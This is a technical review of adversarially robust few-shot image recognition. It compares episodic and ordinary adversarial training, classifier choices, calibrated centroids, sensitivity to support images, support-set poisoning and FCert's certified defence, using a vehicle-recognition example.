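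Training on episodes gave higher accuracy in every 5-shot test. With one shot, it gave lower accuracy twice, both times on Mini-ImageNet. ProtoNet's robust accuracy was 17.69% with episodes and 18.06% without, both worse than guessing, and MAML's clean accuracy was 21.42% with episodes and 25.84% without. A more thorough attack, which started PGD from 20 random points instead of one, widened the gap. On 5-shot Mini-ImageNet, the robust accuracy of R2-D2 models given ordinary training fell from 25.33% to 19.75%, while that of models trained with adversarial querying fell by about one point.

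Oddly, though, training on episodes raised accuracy on clean images by about 19 points for R2-D2 and 21 for ProtoNet. Ordinary training therefore seems to have produced poor features altogether, since episodes would have helped mostly on attacked images if the features had only been fragile. Goldblum and colleagues did not search for good training settings. They combined common settings for PGD training with the ones that MetaOptNet and MAML use for episodes, and these may have suited ordinary training badly.

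### Ordinary training with two additions

Two years later, Subramanya and Pirsiavash reached the opposite conclusion. They too ran ordinary adversarial training with seven-step PGD, for 250 epochs, but they made two additions. The first is weight averaging. During training they kept a second copy of the feature extractor, θ′, and after every step moved it slightly towards the current weights θ:

θ′ ← τθ′ + (1 − τ)θ, with τ = 0.999

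Each step contributes a thousandth of the copy's new value, so the copy mostly reflects roughly the last thousand steps, or a little under two epochs with 38,400 training photographs in batches of 64. Averaging smooths out fluctuations between individual steps. Subramanya and Pirsiavash compare the result to an ensemble of networks from different moments in training, and say that it tends to lie in a flatter region of the loss, where small changes to the weights change the loss less. The system uses the averaged copy, θ′, for new tasks.

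The second addition is a classifier that pulls each class centre towards those of similar base classes, then assigns each query to the nearest of these "calibrated centroids". The paper also tests a plain linear classifier. The table gives clean accuracy and robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255, both on 5-shot Mini-ImageNet. WideResNets have more channels in each layer than ordinary ResNets, and DenseNets feed each layer's output to many later layers.

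| Feature extractor | Adversarial querying | All classes, linear | All classes, calibrated centroids |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 59.32 / 32.18 | 61.35 / 30.63 | 61.30 / 33.41 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 57.11 / 33.62 | 62.93 / 30.52 | 63.60 / 36.06 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 62.41 / 33.62 | 72.11 / 32.29 | 70.13 / 35.40 |
| DenseNet-121 | 56.65 / 17.77 | 57.45 / 27.89 | 58.59 / 32.24 |
| DenseNet-161 | 55.97 / 16.69 | 59.84 / 27.11 | 60.92 / 33.87 |

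With calibrated centroids, ordinary training was more robust than adversarial querying on all five extractors, though by only one to two and a half points on the three ResNets. Adversarial querying has the same robust accuracy on both WideResNets, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. At one shot, adversarial querying was slightly ahead on WideResNet-28-10, by 23.81% to 22.91%.

Adversarial querying had about half the robust accuracy on the DenseNets that it had on ResNet-18, while its clean accuracy was only about three points lower. Its 1-shot robust accuracy on the DenseNets was about 10%, half of what guessing would give. Subramanya and Pirsiavash found it difficult to combine episodes with PGD training on large networks but did not establish why. Ordinary training with a linear classifier also did about three points worse on DenseNets, so these networks may be harder to make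 robust in general. The rest of the drop could come from episodic training or from training settings that nobody adjusted for DenseNets.

### Why the results disagree

Subramanya and Pirsiavash tested their two additions separately on ResNet-18, measuring 5-shot robust accuracy on Mini-ImageNet. The baseline, adversarial querying, reaches 32.18%.

| | Linear classifier | Calibrated centroids |
|---|---|---|
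| Without weight averaging | 27.96 | 30.42 |
| With weight averaging | 30.63 | 33.41 |

Weight averaging and calibrated centroids each add two and a half to three points to ordinary training. It needs both to outperform adversarial querying, so its lead does not come from dropping the episodes alone. In *Adversarially Robust Few-shot Learning through Simple Transfer*, a workshop version of the same work, Subramanya and Pirsiavash also added weight averaging to adversarial querying. Robust accuracy fell from 32.18% to 31.37%, so averaging seems to help only ordinary training. They did not try calibrated centroids with adversarial querying, where the gain might have been as large as it was for ordinary training.

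The choice of classifier can affect robust accuracy as much as the choice of training. Goldblum and colleagues tested R2-D2's feature extractor with three classifiers, all under adversarial querying. 5-shot robust accuracy on Mini-ImageNet was 31.52% with ridge regression, 28.39% with prototypes and 24.68% with a support vector machine. This gap of almost seven points is larger than the six-point gain from training R2-D2 on episodes instead of ordinary training.

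Each team also had to rebuild the method it was arguing against, and the rebuilt versions were sometimes weak. On 5-shot CIFAR-FS, Subramanya and Pirsiavash reported 39.13% robust accuracy for their method, which uses ordinary training, and 34.24% for adversarial querying. But Goldblum and colleagues had reported 44.80% for adversarial querying with R2-D2 on the same dataset, more than five points above ordinary training. On TieredImageNet, a larger dataset with 351 base classes, ordinary training led by 44.64% to 43.73%, which is close to the margin of error.

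Ordinary training has a clearer advantage over methods built on MAML. Subramanya and Pirsiavash repeated the 1-shot Mini-ImageNet test of Wang and colleagues, which uses a smaller attack budget of 2/255. On a four-layer network, the best version of robust MAML, which also used unlabelled images, scored 26.81%, while ordinary training scored 28.76% with a linear classifier and 30.77% with calibrated centroids. On the larger ResNet-18, robust MAML fell to 21.47%, while ordinary training with calibrated centroids rose to 35.59%.

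Training settings may matter more than anything else. Three teams have run ordinary adversarial training on a 12-layer ResNet and measured its accuracy on 5-shot Mini-ImageNet under 20-step PGD at 8/255. Goldblum and colleagues got 22.45% with MetaOptNet's classifier. Subramanya and Pirsiavash got 38.83% with their two additions. In 2022, Dong and colleagues got 47.41% with plain adversarial training and prototypes, and 30.80% with adversarial querying in the same tests. The three teams used different classifiers and training schedules, but no one has shown which difference accounts for the 25-point range. With a range that wide, any single comparison between episodic and ordinary training could favor either one.

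The fairest test is therefore for a single team to train the same network both ways with nearly the same loss. Dong, Koniusz and colleagues (2024) did this in *Adversarially Robust Few-shot Learning via Parameter Co-distillation*, using 5-shot CIFAR-FS and measuring robustness with AutoAttack. With ResNet-18, training on all classes at once instead of on episodes raised robust accuracy from 45.65% to 48.81% but lowered clean accuracy from 68.57% to 66.15%. With the deeper ResNet-34, robust accuracy rose from 49.85% to 53.61% and clean accuracy fell from 72.44% to 69.92%.

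A well-designed episodic method can nearly erase that modest difference. An early example is *Defensive Few-shot Learning* (2019), which Dong and colleagues group with the methods that compare queries to support images in episodes. In their AutoAttack tests on 5-shot Mini-ImageNet, it scored 46.50%, compared with 47.59% for the 2022 method of Dong, Wang and colleagues, which trains on all base classes at once, and 25.72% for adversarial querying. The use of episodes is therefore unlikely to explain adversarial querying's low score.

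### What the choice costs

Subramanya and Pirsiavash timed both methods with WideResNet-28-10 on four graphics cards. Adversarial querying took 1.7 hours per epoch and ordinary training took 0.36 hours. But adversarial querying ran for 60 epochs and ordinary training for 250, so adversarial querying took about 100 hours in total and ordinary training about 90. Computing attacks is most of the work in both methods, and training without episodes still requires it.

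Ordinary training saves more time when the number of labelled images varies. Dong, Wang and colleagues point out that one extractor serves both 1-shot and 5-shot tasks, whereas episodic methods usually train a separate network for each. An operator who receives a second and third photograph of a vehicle would not need to retrain the extractor.

Other kinds of robust training are also easy to swap in. Subramanya and Pirsiavash replaced PGD training with TRADES on 5-shot CIFAR-FS, using a four-layer network, and gained 3.5 points of clean accuracy with almost no change in robustness. They also tried interval bound propagation, which passes the whole range of permitted pixel values through the network and computes the highest and lowest possible score for each class. If the right class wins even in the worst case, no attack within the budget can change the answer. On 1-shot CIFAR-FS, this method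 gave 37.72% clean accuracy and 28.12% under PGD, with a guarantee for 23.25% of queries, only slightly more than guessing would get right.

### RESISTANCE: both kinds of training together

Dong, Koniusz and colleagues combined the two approaches in a method called RESISTANCE, which averages the weights of two networks with the same architecture, one trained on episodes and the other on all base classes at once. They had noticed that training on episodes often spreads one class over several clusters, some of which overlap with other classes, so a weak attack is enough to move an image across a class boundary, while training on all classes forms more distinct clusters.

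Both networks train on the same episodes. The similarity learner works like ProtoNet. If μₙ is the prototype of class n and f(x) the features of a query, it gives class n the probability

p(n | x) = exp(−‖f(x) − μₙ‖²) / Σₖ exp(−‖f(x) − μₖ‖²)

where the sum runs over the classes in the episode. Its loss is

L_s = average over queries of [ −log p(y | x) + λ max over δ within ε of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ) ]

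This has the form of the TRADES loss, where λ weights the robustness penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and increases as they differ more.

The class learner ignores the support images and assigns the same queries to one of all the base classes, 64 in the case of Mini-ImageNet. It has a learned weight vector w for each class:

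q(z | x) = exp(w_z · f(x)) / Σₖ exp(w_k · f(x))

L_c = average over queries of [ −log q(y | x) + λ max over δ within ε of KL( q(x) ‖ q(x + δ) ) ]

The two losses differ only in how the network turns features into probabilities. Dong and colleagues also tried training the class learner on the support images, but this lowered robust accuracy on 5-shot CIFAR-FS by about two points.

After each training step, a third network takes on a little of both learners' weights:

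θ_u ← βθ_u + (1 − β)[ γθ_s + (1 − γ)θ_c ]

Here θ_s and θ_c are the weights of the two feature extractors, and θ_u is their running average. With β = 0.99 and γ = 0.5, the new average is 99% the old average and 0.5% each learner's weights. Subramanya and Pirsiavash averaged one network over time, whereas this formula also averages two networks with each other. If the learners drifted far apart, their average might not work as a network, so for the last ten of the 50 epochs the trainer copies θ_u back into both learners after every tenth step.

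Two further parts keep the learners compatible. PGD normally starts from a random alteration, and because the learners have different losses, it may alter the same photograph in different directions for each. RESISTANCE gives both learners the same starting alteration for each base class. At each step, the trainer adjusts this alteration, within the usual budget, to push the features of that class's images away from their average in all three networks. PGD then continues separately for each learner.

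The other part balances the learning rates, so that the sturdier learner does not dominate the average. The trainer measures how far the attacks change each learner's probabilities and divides the class learner's figure by the similarity learner's to get a ratio κ. If κ is above 1, the class learner is the more vulnerable, and the similarity learner slows down to

η′ = η [ 1 − tanh( τ log κ ) ]

where η is its normal learning rate and τ, here a different constant from the one in weight averaging, is 0.5. If attacks disturb the class learner twice as much, κ is 2 and the similarity learner trains at two-thirds of its normal rate. When the similarity learner is the more vulnerable, the same rule slows the class learner.

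For a new task, the method keeps only the averaged network, which turns the clean support images into features. A logistic regression classifier then learns the new classes from those features.

### Where the improvement comes from

Dong and colleagues added the parts one at a time, with a 12-layer network on 5-shot CIFAR-FS. The scores are in per cent.

| Version | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
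| Class learner alone | 60.22 | 46.95 | 45.84 |
| Both learners with averaged weights | 68.12 | 55.14 | 53.07 |
| Averaged weights and shared starting alterations | 73.17 | 58.99 | 55.72 |
| Averaged weights and balanced learning rates | 71.46 | 60.24 | 56.20 |
| All parts | 74.83 | 61.61 | 58.76 |

Averaging the two learners accounts for a little over seven of the 13 points of robustness, and the other two parts account for the rest. Clean accuracy also rises by almost 15 points, which is unusual because most changes that add robustness lower it.

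To check whether the gain came simply from training two networks instead of one, Dong and colleagues ran the method with two learners of the same kind, starting from different random weights. Two similarity learners reached 46.33% under AutoAttack and two class learners 51.17%, compared with 58.76% for one of each. A larger network also fell short. The ResNet-34 trained on all classes scored 53.61%, with 21.8 million weights against 12.4 million in the 12-layer network. Combining the two kinds of learner seems to matter, at least on this collection.

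Dong and colleagues also tried other ways of combining the learners. Averaging the predictions of two separately trained networks gave 51.73%. Training a third network to reproduce the features of both gave 54.85%. Joining the two sets of features end to end gave a good clean accuracy of 72.06%, but only 32.83% under attack. The longer list of features may have given the attacker more to exploit, though they did not test this.

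Dong and colleagues also saw the difference between the two kinds of training when they varied the balance factor γ. Giving the similarity learner more weight in the average raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy, which agrees with their separate tests of the two learners. An operator can therefore adjust γ to favor either clean or robust accuracy.

RESISTANCE is slow to train because PGD attacks every query once per learner, taking seven steps each time. Dong and colleagues therefore tested versions with single-step attacks. The fastest and most robust of these on 5-shot tasks used N-FGSM, which adds random noise to the image before the step. The table compares three methods on 5-shot Mini-ImageNet with a 12-layer network.

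| Method | AutoAttack, several steps | Hours | AutoAttack, N-FGSM | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust MAML (Wang and colleagues) | 36.12 | 15.6 | 34.53 | 4.8 |
| All classes at once (the 2022 method of Dong, Wang and colleagues) | 47.59 | 10.7 | 44.71 | 3.1 |
| RESISTANCE | 50.52 | 16.9 | 50.35 | 5.3 |

The single-step version of RESISTANCE was almost as robust as the full version and more robust than the full version of either rival, in half the time or less. At one shot, it lost about a point, falling from 33.71% to 32.70%. It also omits the shared starting alterations. These had added more than two points on CIFAR-FS, so they may matter less on Mini-ImageNet, or the random noise may partly replace them.

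RESISTANCE still takes longer than ordinary training on all classes, 16.9 hours against 10.7, and improves robustness on Mini-ImageNet by three points. The improvement on CIFAR-FS was larger, from 50.91% to 58.76%. All these figures, including those for competing methods, come from the team that designed RESISTANCE, and the earlier disputes justify some caution about the exact margins.

### Other ways to train the extractor

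The 2022 method of Dong, Wang and colleagues adds three parts to ordinary adversarial training. A small extra classifier learns to detect from an image's features whether the image has been attacked, which forces the extractor to record that information. A weighting scheme concentrates training on the images whose predicted class PGD can change in the fewest steps and whose loss rises most. A small network called a purifier learns to turn an attacked image's features back into those of the clean image. On 5-shot Mini-ImageNet, each part alone added about one point to the plain version's 47.41% accuracy under PGD, and all three together raised it to 50.71%, even though the attacker had access to the purifier. The plain version already had most of the method's lead over adversarial querying.

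*Long-term Cross Adversarial Training* (2021), a successor to adversarial querying that needs less compute, preserves robustness only with ProtoNet, the simplest of the three learners compared here. On 5-shot Mini-ImageNet under PGD, ProtoNet scored 29.08%, a point more than with adversarial querying, while R2-D2 fell from 31.52% to 25.06% and MetaOptNet from 28.08% to 18.92%.

All of these methods need labelled base classes. *Few-shot Transferable Robust Representation Learning via Bilevel Attacks* (Kim, Ha and Hwang, 2022) removed that requirement with a method known as TROBA. It makes two differently transformed sets of the same images, adapts the feature extractor to each set with a few gradient steps, and attacks both sets. The attack is designed to make the network confuse an image with other images, so it needs no labels. Training then adjusts the extractor's starting weights so that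 the two attacked versions of an image have similar features. The team's 2023 revision, *Learning Transferable Adversarial Robust Representations via Multi-view Consistency*, uses two encoders instead of one. An organisation with many unlabelled pictures of common vehicles could in principle use such a method. In tests across image collections, Dong and colleagues found that TROBA performed about as well as the 2022 all-class method.

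Nayak, Rawal and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Few-shot Learning Without Using any Adversarial Samples*, trained without attacks. They reasoned that adversarial changes mostly affect an image's fine detail, while people recognise objects largely from broad shapes. They first trained a teacher network on clean photographs. They then gave a student network of the same design copies of the photographs, blurred by a filter that removed fine detail, and trained it to match the teacher's outputs for the originals. They strengthened the blur as the student improved. For a new task, the student adapts to the support images and to the unlabelled queries, and the system combines its outputs for several blurred copies of each query.

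The system's results are far better than any others in this literature. On 5-shot CIFAR-FS, its accuracy was 79.79% on clean images, 75.93% under PGD and 77.08% under AutoAttack. On Mini-ImageNet, PGD lowered its accuracy by about half a point, from 66.33% to 65.80%. The whole process took 5,400 seconds on CIFAR-FS, compared with 27,582 seconds for adversarial querying with R2-D2.

There are good reasons to doubt the robust accuracy figures. AutoAttack is a stronger test than PGD, so it should not leave more queries correct. Nayak and colleagues define an adversarial example as an image that fools the student network, but the final answer comes from blurred copies of that image. The attacks therefore seem to have targeted the network without the filter, which then removed much of the damage. A real attacker could target the network and the filter together, because the blur is linear and gradients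 pass through it.

The system also adapts to the clean versions of the queries that the attacker then alters. When it had no access to the queries, its accuracy under PGD on 5-shot CIFAR-FS fell from 75.93% to 61.82%. In the field, an operator may have only one image to classify, and the attacker may have already altered it. The system's scores are not comparable with those of adversarially trained networks until someone has attacked it as a whole.

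The 2025 method *ANROT-HELANet* still trains its own feature extractor but changes how the system summarises and compares classes. It uses the Hellinger distance, which measures how much two probability distributions overlap, instead of the distance between two points. It also adds an attention mechanism and a new contrastive loss. The method reportedly withstands alterations up to an epsilon of 0.30. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 77/255, nearly ten times the usual budget. A claim this large needs a test with AutoAttack, because Subramanya and Pirsiavash found that their own network's accuracy fell to zero as they raised the budget towards 128/255.

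Other recent work does not train an extractor from scratch. *Learning What Not to Learn* and *Evolution-based Region Adversarial Prompt Learning for Robustness Enhancement in Vision-Language Models* (2025) adjust only the prompts of a large pretrained model.

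## Adding a new class from a handful of images

To add a vehicle to a trained recogniser, the operator fits a classifier to the features of the vehicle's few labelled photographs, which takes little time compared with training the recogniser. The operator must decide how much of the network to retrain, which classifier to fit, whether to use information from the base classes, and how far to trust the photographs. Each of the first three decisions can change robust accuracy by several points. The fourth matters because a bad set of photographs can ruin the classifier even when nobody attacks the queries.

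### How much of the network to retrain

MAML updates every weight for each new task, whereas ProtoNet, R2-D2 and MetaOptNet keep the feature extractor fixed. Goldblum and colleagues compared the two approaches by training MAML with adversarial querying, both in its usual form and in a version that updates only the last layer when adapting to a new task. On 5-shot Mini-ImageNet, updating only the last layer raised robust accuracy from 23.07% to 25.15% and clean accuracy from 33.45% to 40.06%.

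Subramanya and Pirsiavash started from an adversarially trained ResNet-18, which has four blocks of layers, and retrained more and more of it on the support images. The table gives robust accuracy on Mini-ImageNet, in per cent.

| Retrained on the support images | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier only | 19.56 | 30.6 |
| Linear classifier and fourth block | 18.17 | 28.33 |
| Linear classifier, fourth and third blocks | 17.46 | 25.72 |

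Goldblum and colleagues give two reasons for freezing the extractor. The first is overfitting, since a block has millions of weights and the linear classifier only a few thousand. The second is that further training on clean images makes the extractor lose the robustness it gained from adversarial training on attacked images. Each step moves its weights towards whatever separates clean images best, including patterns that an attacker can easily disturb. The paper also cites earlier transfer learning work, which found that robustness lies mostly in the early layers and that retraining those layers loses much of it.

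Overfitting should lower clean and robust accuracy together, while forgetting should mainly lower robust accuracy. The ResNet-18 test cannot separate the two because it reports only robust accuracy. In the MAML test, the last-layer version kept 63% of its clean accuracy under attack and the full version kept 69%, so the last-layer version was a better classifier overall but no better at resisting attacks. This result fits overfitting more than forgetting. However, the test also compares training methods, because the last-layer version had updated only that layer from the start.

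Freezing has a practical advantage too. If the extractor changes, the stored features of every vehicle already in the system become out of date.

### Which classifier to fit

With the extractor frozen, a 5-way 5-shot task means separating five classes using 25 points. Averaging weights every image in a class equally, and ridge regression also uses every image. A support vector machine depends only on the images on or inside the margin, so the others could move a little without changing the boundary. With five images per class, a boundary may depend on only one or two of them.

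Goldblum and colleagues trained R2-D2's extractor with each of these classifiers under adversarial querying. Robust accuracy is again in per cent.

| Classifier | Mini-ImageNet, 1-shot | Mini-ImageNet, 5-shot | CIFAR-FS, 1-shot | CIFAR-FS, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 20.59 | 31.52 | 32.33 | 44.80 |
| Support vector machine | 18.81 | 24.68 | 29.57 | 41.90 |
| Class averages | 18.24 | 28.39 | 26.48 | 40.59 |

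Ridge regression leads by two to three points in every column. Clean tests would not have revealed this lead. When Goldblum and colleagues trained the same extractor without a defence, ridge regression and the support vector machine scored nearly the same on unaltered 5-shot Mini-ImageNet queries (73.02% and 73.15%). Goldblum and colleagues did not explain why ridge regression resists attacks better. The support vector machine may do worse because it relies on a few images near the boundary, but that would not explain why class averages also score lower than ridge regression.

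Each extractor in the table was trained with its own classifier, so an operator who swaps the classifier on a finished extractor might see different gaps. Class averages remain the easiest to extend, because a new vehicle adds one average and leaves the others unchanged. The other two classifiers need refitting with images of every class.

### Adversarial training on the support images

Adversarial training on the new images alone does little to make an undefended MAML model robust. On 5-shot Mini-ImageNet, it raised robust accuracy only from 0.03% to 1.55%. With one image per class, robust accuracy reached just 0.20%, and clean accuracy fell from 45.04% to 33.18%. The gain was useful only on Omniglot's much simpler characters, where one-shot robust accuracy rose from 68.46% to 74.66%. Even there, the undefended network already withstood most attacks.

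Adapting on attacked images also does little for a robust network. It raised the robust accuracy of adversarially queried MAML from 23.07% to 23.29%, and that of the last-layer version from 25.15% to 25.32%. Subramanya and Pirsiavash tried the same with a linear classifier on their frozen ResNet-18. With one image per class, robust accuracy was 19.56% after fitting on clean images, 18.83% after fitting on images attacked with seven steps of PGD, and 19.01% with 20 steps. These differences are close to the measurement error, so the extra computation had no measurable benefit.

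We would expect this from a frozen extractor, because the classifier on top can only change how much each feature counts. No choice of weights will help much if the attacker can push every feature a long way, as in an undefended network. If the features are stable, clean images are enough to find reasonable weights.

### Borrowing from similar base classes

Five photographs of a vehicle may all show it in the same light or against the same background, so their average can lie well away from the true centre of the class. The calibrated centroids of Subramanya and Pirsiavash correct for this with the base classes, whose centres rest on hundreds of images each. For one support image with features z, the calibrated centre is

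μ = (z + b₁ + … + bₘ) / (m + 1)

where b₁ to bₘ are the centres of the m base classes closest to z. With several support images, the procedure computes one such centre for each and averages them. The features are square roots of the extractor's outputs, which makes their distribution less lopsided. To classify a query, the system scales its features and all the centres to length one and picks the centre with the largest dot product, which is the one at the smallest angle.

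Take a case with two features and m = 2. The only photograph of a new truck has features (8, 2), and the two nearest base classes, both trucks, have centres at (6, 4) and (7, 6). The calibrated centre is

((8 + 6 + 7)/3, (2 + 4 + 6)/3) = (7, 4)

The photograph lies 14 degrees from the first axis, and the calibrated centre lies 30 degrees from it. Suppose a second new class has its centre at (5, 9), or 61 degrees. The boundary between the two classes runs halfway between their centres, so calibration moves it from about 37.5 degrees to about 45. A query that shows the new truck in more typical light has features (5, 4), or 39 degrees. The system misclassifies this query unless the centre is calibrated. After calibration, an attacker would have to turn the query's feature vector by almost seven degrees to change the answer.

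The correction helps only if the neighbouring base centres lie nearer the true class centre than the photograph does. The shifted boundary also leaves less room for queries from the second class. Each photograph of the new truck class is averaged with two base centres, so the photographs contribute only a third of the class's estimated centre, however many there are.

That share matters more in the field than in the benchmark. Moving a centre towards the base classes does no harm in a standard episode, where they are not possible answers, but it may in a working recogniser. In the example, the angle between the new truck's centre and the nearer base truck's shrinks from about 20 degrees to 4, so the system could easily confuse the two. Subramanya and Pirsiavash did not test recognition with new and base classes together.

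In the standard test, calibrated centroids beat a linear classifier on all four image collections. They raised 5-shot robust accuracy by 2.8 points on Mini-ImageNet, 4.3 on TieredImageNet, 7.3 on CUB and 7.5 on CIFAR-FS. CUB, which contains photographs of 200 bird species, is the closest of the four to a collection of vehicles because every new class has near relatives among the base classes. On CUB, robust accuracy rose from 37.06% to 44.33% and clean accuracy from 69.83% to 71.51%. Part of these gains may come from replacing the linear classifier with nearest centroids. However, calibration itself also seems to help, because when Subramanya and Pirsiavash varied the number of neighbours used for it, m, from zero (no calibration) upwards, they got the best results with two.

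### Why artificial features reduce robustness

Calibrated centroids simplify an earlier method, distribution calibration, which uses the neighbours' covariances as well as their averages. Covariances describe how the features of a class vary together. Distribution calibration draws many artificial feature vectors from a Gaussian distribution with these properties and fits a logistic regression classifier to them. It raised accuracy considerably on ordinary few-shot benchmarks.

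In this comparison, Subramanya and Pirsiavash put all three classifiers on the same adversarially trained ResNet-18, without weight averaging. The table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy on Mini-ImageNet, in per cent.

| Classifier | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, on the real images | 41.40 / 18.25 | 59.30 / 27.96 |
| Logistic regression, with artificial features | 43.72 / 14.18 | 58.04 / 13.97 |
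| Calibrated centroids | 42.56 / 19.57 | 58.22 / 30.42 |

At five shots, artificial features halved robust accuracy, from 27.96% to 13.97%, while clean accuracy fell by little more than a point. Weight averaging reduced the loss, but robust accuracy was still lower with artificial features (19.49%) than with the linear classifier (30.63%). At one shot, artificial features had the highest clean accuracy, so an operator who looked only at that measure would have chosen them and lost more than a fifth of the robustness.

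The likely cause is that the artificial examples exist only as features, with no images for PGD to attack, so the trainer cannot include attacked versions. Subramanya and Pirsiavash suspect that the classifier then fits the clean features too closely and leaves too little room between classes for attacked ones. They did not test this directly, but it would also explain why robust accuracy was no higher with five real images than with one, since the artificial examples outnumber the real ones in both cases.

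### Unlucky photographs

Averages over hundreds of random episodes hide how much the result depends on which support images are drawn. In *On sensitivity of meta-learning to support data*, Agarwal, Yurochkin and Sun (2021) searched for the worst and best support sets among genuine, correctly labelled photographs, without altering any support or query images.

For each 5-way task, the 600 images of every class were divided into 400 candidates for the support set and 200 queries. The search for the worst support set started with a random one. For each position in turn, it tried every available candidate and kept the one that gave the lowest accuracy on the queries. It went through the whole set three times. A search that instead kept the candidate with the highest accuracy found the best sets.

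The classes in one task were snails, red peppers, beds, plains and telephones, with one photograph of each. With one of the first sets of photographs tried in the search, MetaOptNet classified 73.5% of queries correctly. Replacing the snail photograph lowered accuracy to 53.8%, and replacing the red pepper photograph lowered it to 37%. After the search also replaced the other three photographs, accuracy was 2.9%.

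The table gives the worst, average and best accuracy on Mini-ImageNet over many tasks, in per cent.

| Learner | 1-shot | 5-shot | 10-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoNet | 4.7 / 53.4 / 76.5 | 9.5 / 70.6 / 85.3 | 15.4 / 75.9 / 87.3 |
| R2-D2 | 6.1 / 56.1 / 78.2 | 12.0 / 72.0 / 86.6 | 15.8 / 77.3 / 86.7 |
| MetaOptNet | 4.8 / 59.0 / 80.4 | 9.5 / 75.5 / 85.4 | 15.9 / 80.2 / 90.6 |
| MAML | 6.1 / 47.1 / 71.4 | 10.2 / 57.7 / 79.6 | 20.9 / 59.5 / 79.9 |

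Even with ten photographs per class, the worst sets left three of the four learners below the 20% accuracy expected from guessing. Most photographs in the bad sets that Agarwal and colleagues display look normal, so a person checking them would have little reason to reject them.

Such sets must be far less common among random draws than among the sets the search evaluated, or the averages in the table could not be so high. With 400 candidates in each of five classes, there are about ten trillion possible 1-shot sets, and the search was designed to find the worst. In one task, 3,335 of the 3,991 sets it evaluated gave less than 50% accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues also say that harmful support images are not prevalent.

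A rare vehicle's photographs are not a random draw, so the average over random draws is a poor guide to how well they will work. The operator also cannot run the search in reverse to pick the best photographs, because the search needs hundreds of labelled queries of the same vehicle.

The extractor is not the main cause of the low accuracy. In one CIFAR-FS task, a linear classifier fitted to all 400 candidates per class scored 94.3%, while training on the worst single photograph from each class gave 2.9% with the same features. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this gap to the number of features, 2,560 in their MetaOptNet. If each feature varies independently around its class average with standard deviation σ, a typical image lies about √2560 × σ, or 51σ, from the centre of its own class. A boundary based on one image from each class can therefore tilt a long way, even when the classes as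 a whole are cleanly separated.

The paper also proves that, for two such classes, almost any pair of images gives a good classifier if the centres are far enough apart. The distance required by the theorem grows in proportion to the number of features. This condition is sufficient but probably much stricter than necessary, because an image's typical distance from its centre grows only with the square root of that number.

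Agarwal and colleagues then tried to fix the problem by training on the worst support sets the search could find in each episode. With MetaOptNet on CIFAR-FS, this raised worst-case accuracy on the base classes from 9.74% to 93.47%, but on new classes it fell from 5.27% to 4.97%. Training had pulled the base classes into tight, widely spaced clusters, while images of new classes stayed as scattered as before. The study did not examine extractors hardened against altered queries, so it is unknown whether those are more or less sensitive to the choice of support images.

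### Tampered photographs

An attacker who alters a support image can spoil every later answer that depends on it, whereas altering a query spoils only one. *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners* (Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner, 2022) compares two ways of tampering with the support set. In the simpler one, the attacker makes ordinary adversarial images, each intended to fool an already adapted classifier, and adds them to the support set. In the other, the attacker adjusts a group of support images together so that the adaptation step goes wrong.

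When the opponent had an exact copy of the system, the coordinated set did far more damage. Altering a fifth of the support images, which would be one photograph in a class of five, was enough, and the damage extended to queries that weren't used to make the attack.

The coordinated set lost its advantage when the attacker had to build it using a similar model instead of an exact copy. Even when Oldewage and colleagues made only small changes, such as using a second ResNet-18 trained on the same data under similar conditions, the set did not do significantly more harm than ordinary adversarial images. They tried several ways to improve transfer, but none gave the set a clear advantage. They had expected the advantage to carry over, because adversarial images are known to transfer between networks.

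Keeping the extractor private therefore prevents the most damaging form of this attack, though ordinary adversarial images in the support set can still do some harm. An operator who uses a publicly released extractor lacks that protection, because the opponent can download the same one.

### Guaranteeing an answer despite bad images

In ProtoNet, a single bad photograph can move a class's average as far as its features allow. With five photographs, the average shifts by a fifth of the distance that the bad one moves. Wang, Zou and Jia (2024), in *FCert*, replaced this average with one that ignores extreme values. For each query, FCert does the following:

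1. It measures the distance in feature space from the query to each of the K support images of a class.
2. It sorts these distances and discards the K′ largest and the K′ smallest.
3. It averages the rest and repeats the process for every class.
4. It chooses the class with the smallest average.

The guarantee comes from working out the worst an opponent could do by replacing T images in every class with anything at all. To make the chosen class look as distant as possible, the opponent replaces its T closest images with very distant ones. The distances that survive the trimming are then those T places further up the original list, sorted from smallest to largest. To make a rival class look as close as possible, the opponent replaces its T most distant images with very close ones, and the surviving distances are those T places further down. If the chosen class still has the smaller average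 distance, no replacement of T images per class can change the answer.

With five photographs (K = 5) and K′ = 2, only the middle distance remains. Suppose the distances from a query are as follows.

| Class | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck A | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Truck B | 4.0 | 4.6 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 6.0 |

With no bad images, FCert compares distances of 2.5 and 5.1 and chooses truck A, the closer class. With one bad image in each class, the worst case is 2.9 against 4.6, and FCert still chooses truck A. With two, it is 3.4 against 4.0, so truck A is still guaranteed. With three, the opponent controls most of the images in each class, and therefore the middle distance, and can produce any answer.

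A class with K images can tolerate at most (K − 1)/2 bad ones, rounded down, which means none out of one, two out of five and four out of ten. A particular query may tolerate fewer. If truck B's closest photograph were at 3.2 instead of 4.0, two bad images per class could reverse the answer, because 3.4 is larger than 3.2. With five images per class, a query can tolerate two bad images in each class only if every photograph of the correct vehicle is closer to it than any photograph of any other vehicle. To tolerate one, the fourth-closest photograph of the correct vehicle must be closer than the second-closest of every rival.

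Wang, Zou and Jia prove that the limit on bad images calculated for each query cannot be raised without further assumptions, because with one more bad image, some attack produces a tie or a different answer. Accuracy can fall steeply beyond that limit. In a harder test on CUB, with 15 classes, 15 images per class and five distances trimmed from each end, accuracy was 98.0% with no bad images, 94.0% with four attacked images in every class, 53.6% with six and zero with eight. FCert is as fast as ProtoNet and about as accurate when all the images are genuine.

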